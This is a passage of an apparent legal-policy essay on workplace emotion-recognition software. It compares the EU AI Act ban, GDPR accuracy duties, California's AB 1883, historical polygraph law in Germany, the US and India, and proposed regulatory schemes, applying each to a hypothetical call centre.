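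The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) reports that the Commission has drafted new guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and on the transparency duties. The Commission has also promised to review its guidelines on the bans regularly. National authorities enforce Article 5(1)(f) and can fine companies up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No fine for breaking the emotion ban seems to have become public so far.

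### Accuracy duties and the Budapest Bank decision

Data protection law covers much of what the ban leaves out, including inferences from text. Before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority used this law to order Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The authority treated the results as ordinary personal data rather than biometric data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Its decision therefore did not depend on the definition of biometric data, which now causes problems in the AI Act.

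The authority also held that the bank had to weigh its employees' interests separately because their subordinate position made them vulnerable, and it cited the 2021 joint opinion. Unequal power was already a reason in European data protection law two years before Recital 44, and the Hungarian authority did not need to show that the software misread anyone.

The GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate. As Kupiec explains, the data must reflect reality well enough for the purpose, but need not be perfect. This rule is close to the modest validity ground, and whether data satisfies it depends on how the data is used. An employer could perhaps defend keeping the call centre's flags to choose which calls to replay, but would struggle to defend recording each flag as proof that a worker was angry and then cutting her pay.

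An employer can partly avoid the accuracy duty by recording only that the software flagged a call, which is true even if the worker was calm. But if her supervisor then treats the flag as proof of anger, the record's purpose has changed and its accuracy is again in question. Careful wording would not settle the matter anyway, because the GDPR also requires fairness, which Kupiec reads as forbidding organisations to exploit unequal power.

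Kupiec goes further and argues that inner feelings are inherently unverifiable. That would make the accuracy duty very hard to meet, even for systems that qualify for the medical or safety exception. This seems too strict. A psychiatrist's note that a patient is depressed also describes an inner state that no instrument can confirm, yet nobody thinks the GDPR forbids such notes. A system that alerts a nurse to possible distress needs to be right often enough to make checking worthwhile, since the nurse can ask the patient.

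### How California's AB 1883 took shape

California's legislators began with a much broader proposal. Assemblymember Isaac Bryan wrote AB 1883, which the state's labour federation sponsored, and an earlier bill on workplace surveillance, AB 1221, which failed in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1221*. The April version of AB 1883 would have stopped employers from using surveillance tools to infer workers' emotional states, analyse their gait, collect neural data or identify those engaged in legally protected activity, such as organising a union. It also restricted facial recognition and covered independent contractors.

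The Assembly's privacy committee called these practices "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable" in its analysis of that version. It cited companies that sell such tools to show that the technology was real, but said that whether the tools worked as advertised "remains an open question". The committee gave no evidence of its own for either version of the validity ground.

Supporters of the bill used both grounds. The labour federation warned that emotion recognition might wrongly label some workers' speech "aggressive" because of cultural differences. It also described a company that claimed it could create a "union vulnerability index" showing employers where workers were most likely to organise. Such an index would be more dangerous to workers if it were accurate. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, relied almost entirely on harm, arguing that employers wanted access to workers'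 thoughts and feelings in order to control them more completely.

In the objections that the committee reproduced, business groups named uses they considered legitimate, such as detecting shouting or calls for help and flagging inappropriate behaviour towards customers, but did not claim that the tools were accurate. Local governments feared that the bill would cover security cameras and identity badges.

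Later amendments removed the rules on gait, facial recognition and protected activity. They also removed workers' right to sue, a change that the California Hospital Association's *AB 1883 (Bryan, D-Los Angeles)* attributes to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The Assembly approved the amended bill 56 to 8 on 30 August, and the governor signed it a month later.

### What AB 1883 forbids

The final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, prohibits employers from using an AI surveillance tool on employees to collect neural data or for "Recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". A surveillance tool is anything that collects data about employees, including their communications, by means other than a person's direct observation. The prohibition therefore covers software that looks for signs of anger in a worker's messages or voice.

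The California text has no accuracy test and no counterpart to Recital 44. Its only finding is that the subject concerns the whole state, so the law binds even cities with their own charters. The legislature did not state a reason for the ban, so there is no stated reason that better software would remove. A California court that found the wording unclear could consult the committee's analysis, but that analysis concerned a much broader bill.

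The safety clause can be read in two ways. The law does not prohibit a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the two prohibitions. If the final condition applies only to other uses, an employer could infer workers' emotions for safety. If it also applies to safety tools, an employer could use cameras to prevent accidents but could not add emotion recognition. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) reads it the second way.

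The April version clearly allowed safety tools only if they made no AI inferences about emotional states. The legislature later removed those words, which might mean that it wanted a real exception. An intermediate summary on CalMatters' page for the bill listed safety among the exemptions, but the summary of the final law does not, which supports the narrower reading. On the broader reading, a call centre could try to justify anger detection as a way to prevent violence between colleagues. Guidance on the European exception would make that argument difficult in Europe.

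California also exempts employers that develop aircraft for national airspace or products and services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. They may use a prohibited tool only where it is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract. These exemptions avoid a conflict with federal requirements and are not based on accuracy or harm to workers.

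The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, and the penalty is up to $500 for each violation. Barnes & Thornburg notes that the total depends on whether a violation means one employee, one use or one incident. For a call centre that analysed 10,000 calls by 100 workers, the maximum would be $50,000 if violations were counted per worker and $5 million if they were counted per call. A court can also award punitive damages and order the employer to stop.

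The table compares the two laws, using the Commission's reading of the European ban.

| Practice | EU, Article 5(1)(f) | California, AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a worker's anger from her voice | Banned | Banned |
| Inferring a worker's anger from her written messages | Not covered | Banned |
| Inferring from a worker's face that she plans to resign | Banned, though others dispute this | Not mentioned |
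| Inferring a job applicant's emotions from their face | Banned | Probably not covered |
| Inferring a student's emotions from their face | Banned | Not covered |
| Using a certified medical device that infers a worker's emotions | Exempt if strictly necessary | No medical exemption |

California's ban fits the argument from unequal power more closely than the European ban does, because it applies to employers whatever kind of data they use. But it lacks an exception that would be consistent with that argument. An employer that gives an autistic worker software for interpreting colleagues' expressions may be using AI to infer employees' emotional states, even if only that worker sees the results. The Commission expressly permits this kind of help, while in California its legality may depend on whether a court considers the software a surveillance tool.

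## What lie-detector law shows about bans based on unreliability

Long before anyone sold emotion recognition, police and employers were using the polygraph, or lie detector, and courts and legislatures had to choose a ground for restricting it. Some restricted it because it was unreliable (the validity ground), and others because they thought nobody should extract thoughts from an unwilling person (the harm ground). Their decisions offer some evidence of how durable each ground is.

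### How a polygraph test works

A polygraph records changes in a person's blood pressure, pulse, breathing and skin conductivity, which rises with sweating. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, described the control-question test in BGH (1998). The examiner asks ten questions. Three concern the crime, such as "Did you steal the watch?" Three or four are control questions about older misdeeds, such as whether the suspect ever took anything valuable at school, and the examiner words them so that the suspect will probably lie or feel unsure. The rest are neutral. The examiner compares the reactions to the crime and control questions, scores each difference from −3 to +3 and adds up the scores. A total of −6 or below indicates guilt, +6 or above indicates innocence, and anything between is inconclusive.

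In theory, a guilty person reacts more strongly to the questions about the crime, and an innocent person to the control questions. The examiner makes a reverse inference from a bodily reaction to a lie. But an innocent man may dread a question about the crime because he could lose his job or custody of his children. Vieten (2023) points out in *Die (Un)zulässigkeit des Lügendetektors* that the device measures arousal but cannot show what caused it.

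Another version tests whether the suspect recognises details of the crime, rather than whether they are lying. The examiner asks five or six questions, such as where the stolen watch was, and offers six answers to each. Someone who doesn't know the details should react most strongly to the right answer about one time in six, and in a five-question test would do so on every question about once in 7,776 tests. Inferring recognition is much more specific than inferring a lie. But the test fails once the suspect has learned the details from the police or the charges, because an innocent person will then recognise them too.

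### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US Department of Energy, which used polygraph tests to screen staff at its laboratories, requested the review that the National Research Council published as *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The review committee measured accuracy from 57 studies, most of them of mock crimes. It concluded that tests about a specific incident can separate lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people who have not learned to beat them. The median accuracy index across 52 sets of laboratory results was 0.86, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The index is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the charts than a randomly chosen truthful person. The committee thought accuracy outside the laboratory was almost certainly lower.

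Screening is harder than investigating a crime, because there is no specific event to ask about. An employee may not know whether a chat with a former colleague counts as revealing classified information. Spies are also very rare. The committee calculated what would happen if 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, took a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it expected any real polygraph to achieve. The last column follows from the committee's figures.

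| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

The second setting classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. If a test caught eight spies and half the people who failed it were spies, it could fail only eight of the 9,990 loyal employees. The committee did not expect the polygraph to approach that accuracy, because the bodily responses it measures are ambiguous and more investment would bring only modest improvements. It advised agencies that used the test to treat a failure as grounds for investigation but never for punishment.

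The committee also thought that polygraph screening might deter spies and prompt confessions because people believe it works. Similarly, a call centre could make its workers sound cheerful with software that measured nothing, as long as they believed it worked. An employer who wants this effect can admit that the device detects poorly and still want to keep it.

### Germany's change of grounds

In 1954 Germany's Bundesgerichtshof excluded the polygraph from criminal proceedings, even when suspects consented and regardless of its scientific merit. The judges objected that it records unconscious bodily processes closely connected with the state of a person's soul, so suspects cannot help answering. They held that this violated the freedom of will protected by the constitution's guarantee of human dignity.

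The BGH changed its mind in 1998. A Mannheim court had convicted a man of sexually abusing a child after refusing his request for a polygraph test to support his denial, partly on the ground that the test would make him a mere object of the proceedings. The BGH rejected this reasoning. It held that dignity includes the freedom to decide for oneself, so a state that denies an accused man a test he wants is protecting him against his will. Judges may also take account of other involuntary reactions, such as blushing and heavy sweating.

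Another argument in the 1998 ruling depended on the polygraph's failings. The judges in 1954 had feared that the device gave insight into the soul, but the 1998 judges replied that it does not, because no pattern of bodily reactions corresponds clearly to a particular mental state. This is close to Castro's argument that a system that cannot detect feelings cannot violate privacy, and it implies that a much better device could revive the 1954 objection.

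The man still lost, because the court found the control-question test wholly unsuitable as evidence. It dismissed published hit rates of 70 to 90 per cent, largely because of the ground-truth problem. Of 402 Canadian police cases, for example, researchers could use only the 89 whose results they could check. The test had indicated guilt in 52 of those. Researchers checked these 52 results against confessions, only one of which was supported by physical evidence.

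This method can make a worthless test look accurate. If examiners tossed a coin, half of guilty suspects would "fail", some would confess under the questioning that followed, and each confession would be counted as a success for the test. Guilty suspects who "passed" would face less questioning and rarely confess, so the study would include few of these errors.

The court accepted that the test could have some value as evidence if enough research showed that certain reactions are closely associated with lying, whatever the reason. This is a modest objection to the test's validity, which better research could overcome. The court also argued that a hit rate describes a group and shows nothing about an individual case. Taken literally, this argument would make any level of accuracy irrelevant and discredit most medical tests too.

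In 2010 the court ruled that its objections to the control-question test would stand even if the results had slight value as evidence, according to the case note *Untersuchung mittels eines Polygraphen (Lügendetektor) als ungeeignetes Beweismittel*. Some lower courts disagreed. In 2013 a local court in Bautzen, Saxony, and the higher regional court in Dresden treated the tests as suitable and admissible, according to *Einsatz von Lügendetektoren vor Gericht*, a statement by Bundeskoordinierung that calls the rulings a scandal. The introduction to *Wahrheitsermittlung per Lügendetektor?*, a 2018 interview in the German law journal NJW, reports that the Bautzen court had recently acquitted a defendant in a child abuse case after a polygraph test.

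If lie detectors became highly accurate, a German defendant could probably use a test he had asked for. The police probably still could not force one on him, because the German court withdrew its 1954 objections only for people who consent. Austria's supreme court adopted the 1954 reasoning in OGH (1977), applied it regardless of consent, and has never made the German exception. Its summary of the rule also lists a case from 2019.

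### Disputed reliability in *United States v. Scheffer*

Edward Scheffer, an American airman, tested positive for methamphetamine in 1992. A polygraph test three days later supported his claim that he had not knowingly taken it, but a military rule of evidence bars all polygraph results from courts-martial. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that the rule did not violate his right to present a defence.

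A majority agreed that there was no scientific consensus on the polygraph's reliability. Some studies put its accuracy at about 87 per cent and others at little better than a coin toss. Justice Clarence Thomas also argued that judging honesty is the jury's job and that disputes about tests would distract from the trial, but only three other justices joined him on these points.

The US Supreme Court allowed the president to exclude polygraph evidence but did not require every court to do so. Most states excluded it too, but New Mexico generally admitted it. An accurate polygraph would remove the majority's reason for allowing a complete exclusion. Justice Anthony Kennedy already doubted that such a rule was wise, and wrote that a later case might present a stronger argument for admitting the evidence. Thomas's point about the jury would still apply, since jurors might defer even more to a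 machine with a good record, but that is a strange reason to withhold the evidence from them if the machine is usually right.

Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, objecting that the rule applied no matter how reliable a test was. He added that the Defense Department had given more than 400,000 polygraph examinations since 1981 and routinely used the results in official decisions. The government could reply that a test may be good enough for one use and not for another. But its own screening programme is a poor example of this, because the National Research Council later found the polygraph least defensible for that kind of screening.

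### The American ban for private employers

In the 1980s, examiners in the United States gave more than two million polygraph tests a year, mostly for private employers. The Congressional Research Service (1985) reported the psychologist David Raskin's estimate that the test was 90 per cent accurate in criminal investigations but might be no better than chance in employment. Suspects could also refuse the test, while employees who refused might lose their jobs.

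The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources, in *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), put validity first. About 70 per cent of tests were for job applicants, 15 per cent were random checks on staff and 15 per cent were for investigations into specific incidents. The committee found some evidence of validity only for the investigations, so its bill regulated those tests and banned the other two kinds. One witness calculated that the tests wrongly labelled at least 400,000 honest workers as deceptive each year. The committee also noted that even a 95 per cent accurate test would accuse 47 innocent people in a group of 1,000. That figure is consistent with one person in 20 lying, in which case about half of the accusations would be false.

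Some of the committee's objections did not depend on accuracy. It reported that many employers and examiners manipulated the process and critics objected to the deliberate use of fear. One noted examiner had called the polygraph "the best confession-getter since the cattle-prod". According to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes Worker Polygraph Test Ban*, House supporters of the ban cited both the tests' unreliability and the threat to protections against job discrimination, while opponents said employers needed the tests to prevent theft.

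The US *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* forbids most private employers to require, request or even suggest a lie-detector test. According to Cross's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1989), the Act eliminated 85 per cent of the tests then in use. Its definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers and similar devices used to judge honesty. The Act therefore probably bars an American call centre from using voice software to decide whether a worker is lying, but it does not bar the centre from using similar software to decide whether she is angry.

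Congress exempted government employers and allowed federal agencies to test intelligence staff and many defence contractors. Private employers may use a polygraph, but no other lie detector, in three situations:

- Certain security firms may test applicants for jobs guarding sensitive sites or valuables.
- Companies that handle controlled drugs may test applicants who would have direct access to them, and may test employees in some investigations.
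- Any employer may ask an employee to take a test while investigating a specific loss, if the employee had access to the property and the employer reasonably suspects her.

Only the exemption for specific losses follows the committee's evidence. Employers may test applicants for guard and drug-company jobs, although the committee had found no scientific evidence that such tests were reliable. The government exemption lets agencies search for rare spies among thousands of loyal employees. Congress seems to have made exceptions where it thought the stakes were high, much as the EU did when it left border control out of its ban on emotion recognition.

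Even where a private employer may use the polygraph, the examiner may not ask about religion, politics, sexual behaviour, unions or opinions on race. This limit protects privacy, and it would make as much sense if the polygraph were perfectly accurate. The employer also may not punish anyone based on the test result alone, a rule that mainly guards against error.

If lie detectors became much more accurate, the Act would still apply, because Congress wrote no accuracy threshold into it. But employers would have a strong argument for repeal, since the Senate committee justified most of its ban by the lack of evidence that the tests worked.

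### India's protection of mental privacy

In *Smt. Selvi & Ors. Versus State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court of India considered the polygraph together with narcoanalysis and a brain-wave test. In narcoanalysis, investigators question a person who has been given a drug that lowers inhibitions. The brain-wave test is meant to show whether someone recognises details of a crime. The court ruled that nobody may force a person to undergo any of the three, in a criminal investigation or otherwise.

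The judges based their decision partly on the techniques' unreliability. They quoted the National Research Council's doubts about the polygraph and held that such techniques conflict with the requirement to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But they also objected to the compulsion itself. They distinguished the privacy of the body from the privacy of mental processes, and held that the constitution protects a person's choice between speaking and remaining silent.

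The police may still take blood by force and compare the DNA, which can be extremely accurate evidence against a suspect. The court accepted this because a blood sample is physical evidence and does not make the suspect reveal what she knows. It also quoted *Rochin v. California*, a 1952 American ruling, which said that courts must exclude coerced confessions "even though statements contained in them may be independently established as true".

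The Supreme Court of India allowed voluntary tests in criminal cases with safeguards such as access to a lawyer and consent recorded before a magistrate. The results are still inadmissible because the person has no conscious control over the responses. This reasoning resembles the German objection of 1954. However, prosecutors may use evidence that a voluntary test helped the police to find. For example, if a suspect's reactions lead the police to a buried knife, the knife can be used as evidence even if the polygraph is unreliable.

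The ban on forced tests would therefore probably survive even if the tests became much more accurate, although the argument about fair trials would be much weaker. The government would also have a better case for exceptions in emergencies. It had argued that the tests could help prevent terrorist attacks. The judges replied that constitutional rights do not give way to such needs, and that slow, uncertain tests would be of doubtful use in an emergency. Only the second reply depends on how well the tests work.

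### How long each ground lasts

None of these rules has been tested by a sharp rise in accuracy. According to the Senate committee, the polygraph's basic technology had hardly changed since the 1920s, and the National Research Council did not expect much improvement. Restrictions based on unreliability can evidently last for decades when a technology barely improves. Emotion recognition may improve much faster, so the history of the polygraph does not show that an emotion recognition ban based only on validity would last as long.

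German judges, by contrast, dropped harm as a ground for banning lie-detector tests after 44 years, without any breakthrough in lie detection, because they came to believe that a person who wants the test should be free to take it. Better technology doesn't undermine a ban based on harm, but such a ban can fail if the harm doesn't justify stopping people who consent.

The BGH considered whether voluntary tests would put pressure on suspects who declined them, and reasoned that a court may not hold a refusal against anyone. That safeguard is weaker in a call centre, where a manager need not explain why one worker got better shifts. The American Act addresses this by forbidding employers even to ask workers to take a test, and by preventing workers from waiving their rights in advance.

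The German court also used the polygraph's unreliability to dismiss part of the objection based on human dignity. If a legislature defended a ban on emotion recognition by claiming that the software reveals nothing about anyone's mind, a court could similarly use that claim to dismiss the legislature's privacy argument.

### Where the comparison fails

The German and American judgments concern evidence at trial, and neither prohibits the device. Criminal courts exclude evidence for reasons that don't apply in a call centre, such as the judge's duty to reach an independent verdict. A defendant also has a lawyer and a chance to challenge the examiner, while a worker may never learn why her bonus shrank. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act is the closest precedent because it addresses the same imbalance of power between employers and workers.

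People who take a polygraph test also know they are being tested. They sit with sensors attached, hear each question and can disrupt the test by biting their tongue or doing mental arithmetic. The German court treated the need for their cooperation as a sign that the suspect remains a participant rather than a mere object. Voice software runs on every call and needs no cooperation, so the argument from dignity is arguably stronger against it than against the polygraph. India's rule against forced self-incrimination is harder to apply, because a worker talking to a customer is not answering questions about herself. The Indian court's idea of mental privacy fits her situation better.

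Lies are also easier to check than feelings, because later evidence can show whether a suspect lied, as when a stolen watch turns up in another man's flat. A vendor of emotion recognition would therefore find it harder to prove its product accurate than polygraph examiners have. Even for polygraphs, researchers in the Canadian study had no reliable way to check the result in 313 of the 402 cases.

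## Rules that would still apply if accuracy improved

A legislature can make its restrictions on emotion recognition depend on how well the software works, either by banning it until the science improves or by letting employers use it once they have proved that it works. It could instead ban the software in certain relationships without setting an accuracy threshold, as Congress did for lie detectors. It could also treat invalidity and harm as separate reasons for a ban, either of which is enough. All of these rules could forbid the call centre's present software, but they would not all forbid a much better product.

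### Bans that end when the software works

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that people should first ask whether a system works, because a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. They collected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which an AI failure reportedly caused harm. They complain that policymakers and critics usually assume AI does what its sellers claim.

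Some of the failures came from bad engineering, and others from attempting tasks that no system could perform. Raji and colleagues call a task conceptually impossible when nothing observable has a plausible connection to the target, as with reading "criminality" from a face. They call a task practically impossible when the necessary data do not exist, as with predicting crime, since nobody has accurate records of when and where crimes occur. Better data might end a ban on a practically impossible task, but not on a conceptually impossible one. Raji and colleagues discuss emotion detection under conceptual impossibility, but concede that arguments for this kind of impossibility sometimes rest on contested grounds and may need further evidence of failure.

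Sharma prefers arguments about function because arguments about harm can turn into "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that relies on the hype it attacks. For example, Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion recognition to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. A ban on police use at protests would address that worry, but it would not protect job applicants and might help vendors by implying that their products work.

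The concern that a ban implies these inferences work is a fair warning about how to campaign, but a weak reason to rely on validity alone. A law that forbids employers from inferring anger need not imply that anyone can infer it, just as a rule against bribing referees doesn't imply that bribes change results.

Both papers also recommend consumer law. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. But this law mainly protects buyers, and the call centre, not the worker, bought the software. A claim also stops being misleading once the product improves.

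Defenders of a temporary ban can argue that it keeps useful technology available for later, and that legislators can pass a separate law against harm if they need one. But by then employers will have bought the software and will lobby to keep it.

### Permission that the employer has to earn

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes putting the burden of proof on whoever relies on an inference. An employer would have to present a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim it makes about people. The case would have to show that the output means what the employer says it means, that the evidence supports this in the setting studied, and that the result carries over to the employer's own staff.

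In the main example, an employer uses a model that accurately predicts how long recruits stay, and rejects applicants with low scores as lacking diligence. People also leave because of bad managers or better offers, so the model has not measured diligence. No one has shown that rejecting these applicants improves recruitment, either. The employer would have to stop claiming that low scores show a lack of diligence, including in its guidance to managers, and could not reject applicants automatically until it had evidence to support doing so.

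An assessor would reach one of four findings:

- The claim has no defensible meaning, so the employer must reformulate or withdraw it.
- The claim makes sense but the evidence is too thin, so the employer must find more, narrow the use or refrain.
- The evidence supports a limited use, so the employer may make only that use, subject to other laws.
- The evidence contradicts the claim, so the employer must stop relying on it and reconsider past decisions.

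A call centre whose flags matched listeners' opinions, for instance, could perhaps record that a worker sounded angry but not that she was angry.

*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) describes a similar scheme for generative AI that requires providers to get a licence before entering the market, and objects that licensing and prohibition are "two sides of the same coin". They do have the same effect while no vendor can meet the standard. Once a vendor can, it only has to submit its evidence to get a licence, but under a ban it would have to persuade a legislature to change the law.

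More inferences would be permitted as accuracy improves, but within limits. Mukundan and colleagues would also weigh benefits against harms and ask whether a less intrusive method would do. They add that strong validation cannot override independent legal limits, so a legislature could require a Validity Case and still ban some valid inferences.

### Bans by setting or relationship

A legislature can decide who may not infer what about whom, regardless of a vendor's test results. California took this approach in AB 1883, and the EU partly did so in Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act. Prégent's principle that emotional data should stay out of performance reviews would work the same way.

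A ban on inferring mental states in the workplace may cover software that an autistic worker uses to read colleagues' expressions. A legislature could avoid this by basing the rule on the relationship between employer and worker, and limiting it to inferences that the employer obtains or acts on. Such a rule would also protect a courier who has no workplace, and it could be extended to lenders and their borrowers.

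A ban that applies regardless of accuracy would make some accurate and harmless uses illegal. Its defenders can reply that an inspector only has to find the software, without settling a dispute about error rates, and that the law can list exceptions.

### The right to reasonable inferences

If either invalidity or harm is enough to forbid an inference, an employer has to answer both objections, and better accuracy addresses only the first. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt made an early proposal of this kind in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argue that European data protection law gives people some control over the data that organisations collect about them, but very little over the conclusions organisations draw from it.

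The right proposed by Wachter and Mittelstadt would apply to "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages a reputation, or probably will. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and an organisation uses it for important decisions. They leave open whether a law should require both conditions instead of either one.

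Before using such inferences at scale, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference and why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and show that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. From 2010, German law required lenders to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data for credit scores, but that provision is no longer in force.

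Only the last of the three justifications becomes easier to give as the software improves. A call centre with a very accurate detector would still have to explain why it is acceptable to base a worker's pay on her tone of voice.

The right is weaker once an inference has been made, because a person could contest it and supply more information, but the organisation would not have to change its conclusion. Wachter and Mittelstadt defend this limit because it respects private organisations' freedom to make their own judgements. They expect organisations to correct checkable mistakes willingly, such as a wrong belief that someone owns a home, because both sides benefit from accurate data. A disputed label of anger cannot be checked in that way, and an employer that is free to reject the challenge has little reason to remove it.

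### Neural-data laws and the UNESCO recommendation

Horiuchi (August 2026) begins with a gap between laws. Suppose an employer receives a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. The score could come from a headband that reads brain signals or from software that analyzes the applicant's writing. Everything else is the same in both cases, including the score's accuracy and the employer's decision.

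Several laws treat information about mental states differently depending on whether it comes from the nervous system or from other sources. California's SB 1223 of 2024 made neural data a sensitive category in the state's consumer privacy law, but defined it as data from measuring the nervous system and expressly excluded anything inferred from other sources. Colorado's law of the same year covers neural data only as biological data used, or intended to be used, for identification. An employer that used neural data to detect stress in workers it had already identified might fall outside that law. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information that comes from it, but did not create detailed rules for other data.

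European law also protects emotion data differently depending on its source. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), in *EU law and emotion data*, point out that heart rate and skin conductance count as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, while facial expressions, voice and text that reveal the same emotion generally do not.

UNESCO took a broader view in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which member states adopted in November 2025. According to Horiuchi, paragraph 17 calls for consistent principles for neural, indirect neural and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states. Paragraph 83 recommends tiered regulation based on risk, and paragraphs 85 and 86 recommend that states consider treating all such data as sensitive.

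UN News (2025) notes that the recommendation is not binding, but Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* suggests that it could become a starting point for binding laws. The recommendation also still treats some data sources differently. A brochure by UNESCO's Canadian, German and British commissions gives eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance as examples of non-neural data, but not text. Paragraph 124 requires that workers opt in individually to neurotechnology and help decide on its use, which would cover a headband but apparently not voice software. Other limits in the brochure apply to any data that allow inferences about mental states. Employers may not collect or use such data for illegitimate purposes, for purposes the workers have not agreed to, or outside the workplace and working hours. They also may not share the data outside the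 business without the workers' explicit prior approval and a legal basis.

Horiuchi takes two ideas from the recommendation: the rule should still apply if the data source changes, and duties should vary with risk. The rest of the scheme is Horiuchi's own.

### Horiuchi's trigger and the two ways of doing harm

The scheme applies when three conditions hold. First, technology must produce or materially shape a representation, such as a score, label or alert, or be configured to do so. Second, someone must present or treat the representation as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, intends or is disposed. Third, the representation must be reasonably linkable to an identifiable person.

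Coverage depends on how people use the output, not on what the vendor calls it. A call centre that renamed its "angry" label "raised voice" would still be covered if supervisors treated the new label as a sign of anger. A supervisor's unaided impression would not be covered, nor would a heart-rate reading that nobody interprets as anxiety.

Horiuchi separates an "error pathway", in which an institution relies on a bad inference, from a "success pathway", in which a good inference exposes a secret or a weakness. Two sets of duties address these pathways. Epistemic duties concern validity, uncertainty, differences between groups, and the chance to contest a result. Intrusion-and-power duties concern hidden collection, meaningful refusal, limits on purpose and access, and collective oversight. An organisation may owe both, and neither set can substitute for the other, so it cannot justify secret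 inference by improving validation or an invalid clinical test by obtaining consent.

Duties begin when someone sets up a system to collect data for inferring mental states, and more apply when the system produces a result and when someone uses it. If the data was collected secretly, getting consent later does not excuse the secrecy. The organisation must also record how the system was calibrated, the context it was calibrated for, and whether people cooperated or resisted. In a call centre, these records would show whether the vendor tested the system before or after workers learned to sound cheerful for the software.

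### Seven questions, three tiers and presumptive prohibition

An assessor works through seven questions in order:

1. Do the three conditions for coverage hold? If not, the scheme does not apply.
2. Does the system intervene on the person in a closed loop without consent? If so, the practice is presumptively prohibited.
3. Is the collection, inference or use hidden from the person?
4. Does the result feed a major decision, for instance about employment, education, credit or policing? If so, Tier 3 applies.
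5. Would refusing cost the person something substantial, with no equivalent alternative? If so, Tier 3 applies.
6. Is there invasive collection, close integration with the body, continuous monitoring, disclosure of a core attribute to others, or special vulnerability? If so, at least Tier 2 applies.
7. Could the system foreseeably make a serious intervention error that is hard to reverse? If so, at least Tier 3 applies.

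In a closed loop, the system reads a person's state and uses the reading to change an intervention, with no independent human decision in between. The definition covers only interventions that can constrain or redirect the person's body, treatment, communication or reflective choice, so ordinary changes to a screen layout do not count.

Secrecy alone does not lead to prohibition. Horiuchi's other route requires a combination of conditions:

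(hidden practice or costly refusal) and core attribute and (major decision or personalised manipulation)

Core attributes include mental health, religious or political commitment, intention, and highly sensitive personality traits, but not every momentary reaction. Personalised manipulation means exploiting an inferred weakness to impair someone's reflective choice. An organisation that wants an exception must show that it has legal authority, that the exception is necessary and proportionate, and that no less restrictive alternative exists. The exception also needs independent authorisation and a time limit.

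Tier 1 covers uses such as a mood diary that stays on its owner's phone, and requires a plain explanation of what the app infers and how uncertain the inference is. Tier 2 adds renewable permission and validation for the stated use. Tier 3 requires validation for the actual use, independent review, and a human reviewer with authority to disregard the result. An institution that uses the result to make decisions must also, where feasible, offer an equivalent route that doesn't use the inference. A body such as a works council must be able to examine the practice as a whole.

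### The call centre under each rule

The table applies these rules to the call centre under the following assumptions:

- The software attaches anger flags to each worker's name, and the monthly count affects her pay.
- Workers know about the software but cannot refuse it without risking their jobs.
- The purpose is neither medical nor protective.
- The data come from a camera, from a non-invasive headband that only records, or from call transcripts and messages. All three are equally accurate.
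- At low accuracy, one flag in six is right. At high accuracy, nine in ten are right for every group of workers, judged by confidential self-reports on the employer's own calls.
- The temporary ban ends when nine flags in ten are right, and the relationship ban covers every technical inference by an employer about its workers' mental states.
- Anger on a call is a momentary reaction, not a core attribute, and pay counts as a major decision.

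Horiuchi classifies only the neural and text versions of the hiring case and puts both in Tier 3. Results marked "applied" come from applying a rule's terms to the call centre, and the rule's proposers have not stated those results themselves.

| Rule | Low accuracy | High accuracy | Face, neural signals and text | Origin of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary validity ban | Banned | Allowed | Treated alike | Applied |
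| Validity Case | Not allowed for pay | Allowed if the employer also justifies the effect on pay | Treated alike, but each needs its own evidence | Applied |
| Relationship ban | Banned | Banned | Treated alike | Applied |
| Right to reasonable inferences | Not allowed, because the employer cannot show reliability | Allowed only if the employer also justifies the data and the purpose | Treated alike, though some data may be harder to justify | Applied |
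| Horiuchi's scheme | Tier 3, and the employer fails the duty to validate | Tier 3, with the duties about power still in force | Treated alike | Tier 3 for neural and text data is Horiuchi's result in hiring; the rest is applied |
| Article 5(1)(f), as the Commission reads it | Banned for biometric data | Banned for biometric data | Covers faces, and neural signals if they count as biometric, but not text | Applied |
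| Law limited to neural data | Extra privacy safeguards | The same safeguards | Covers neural signals only | Applied |

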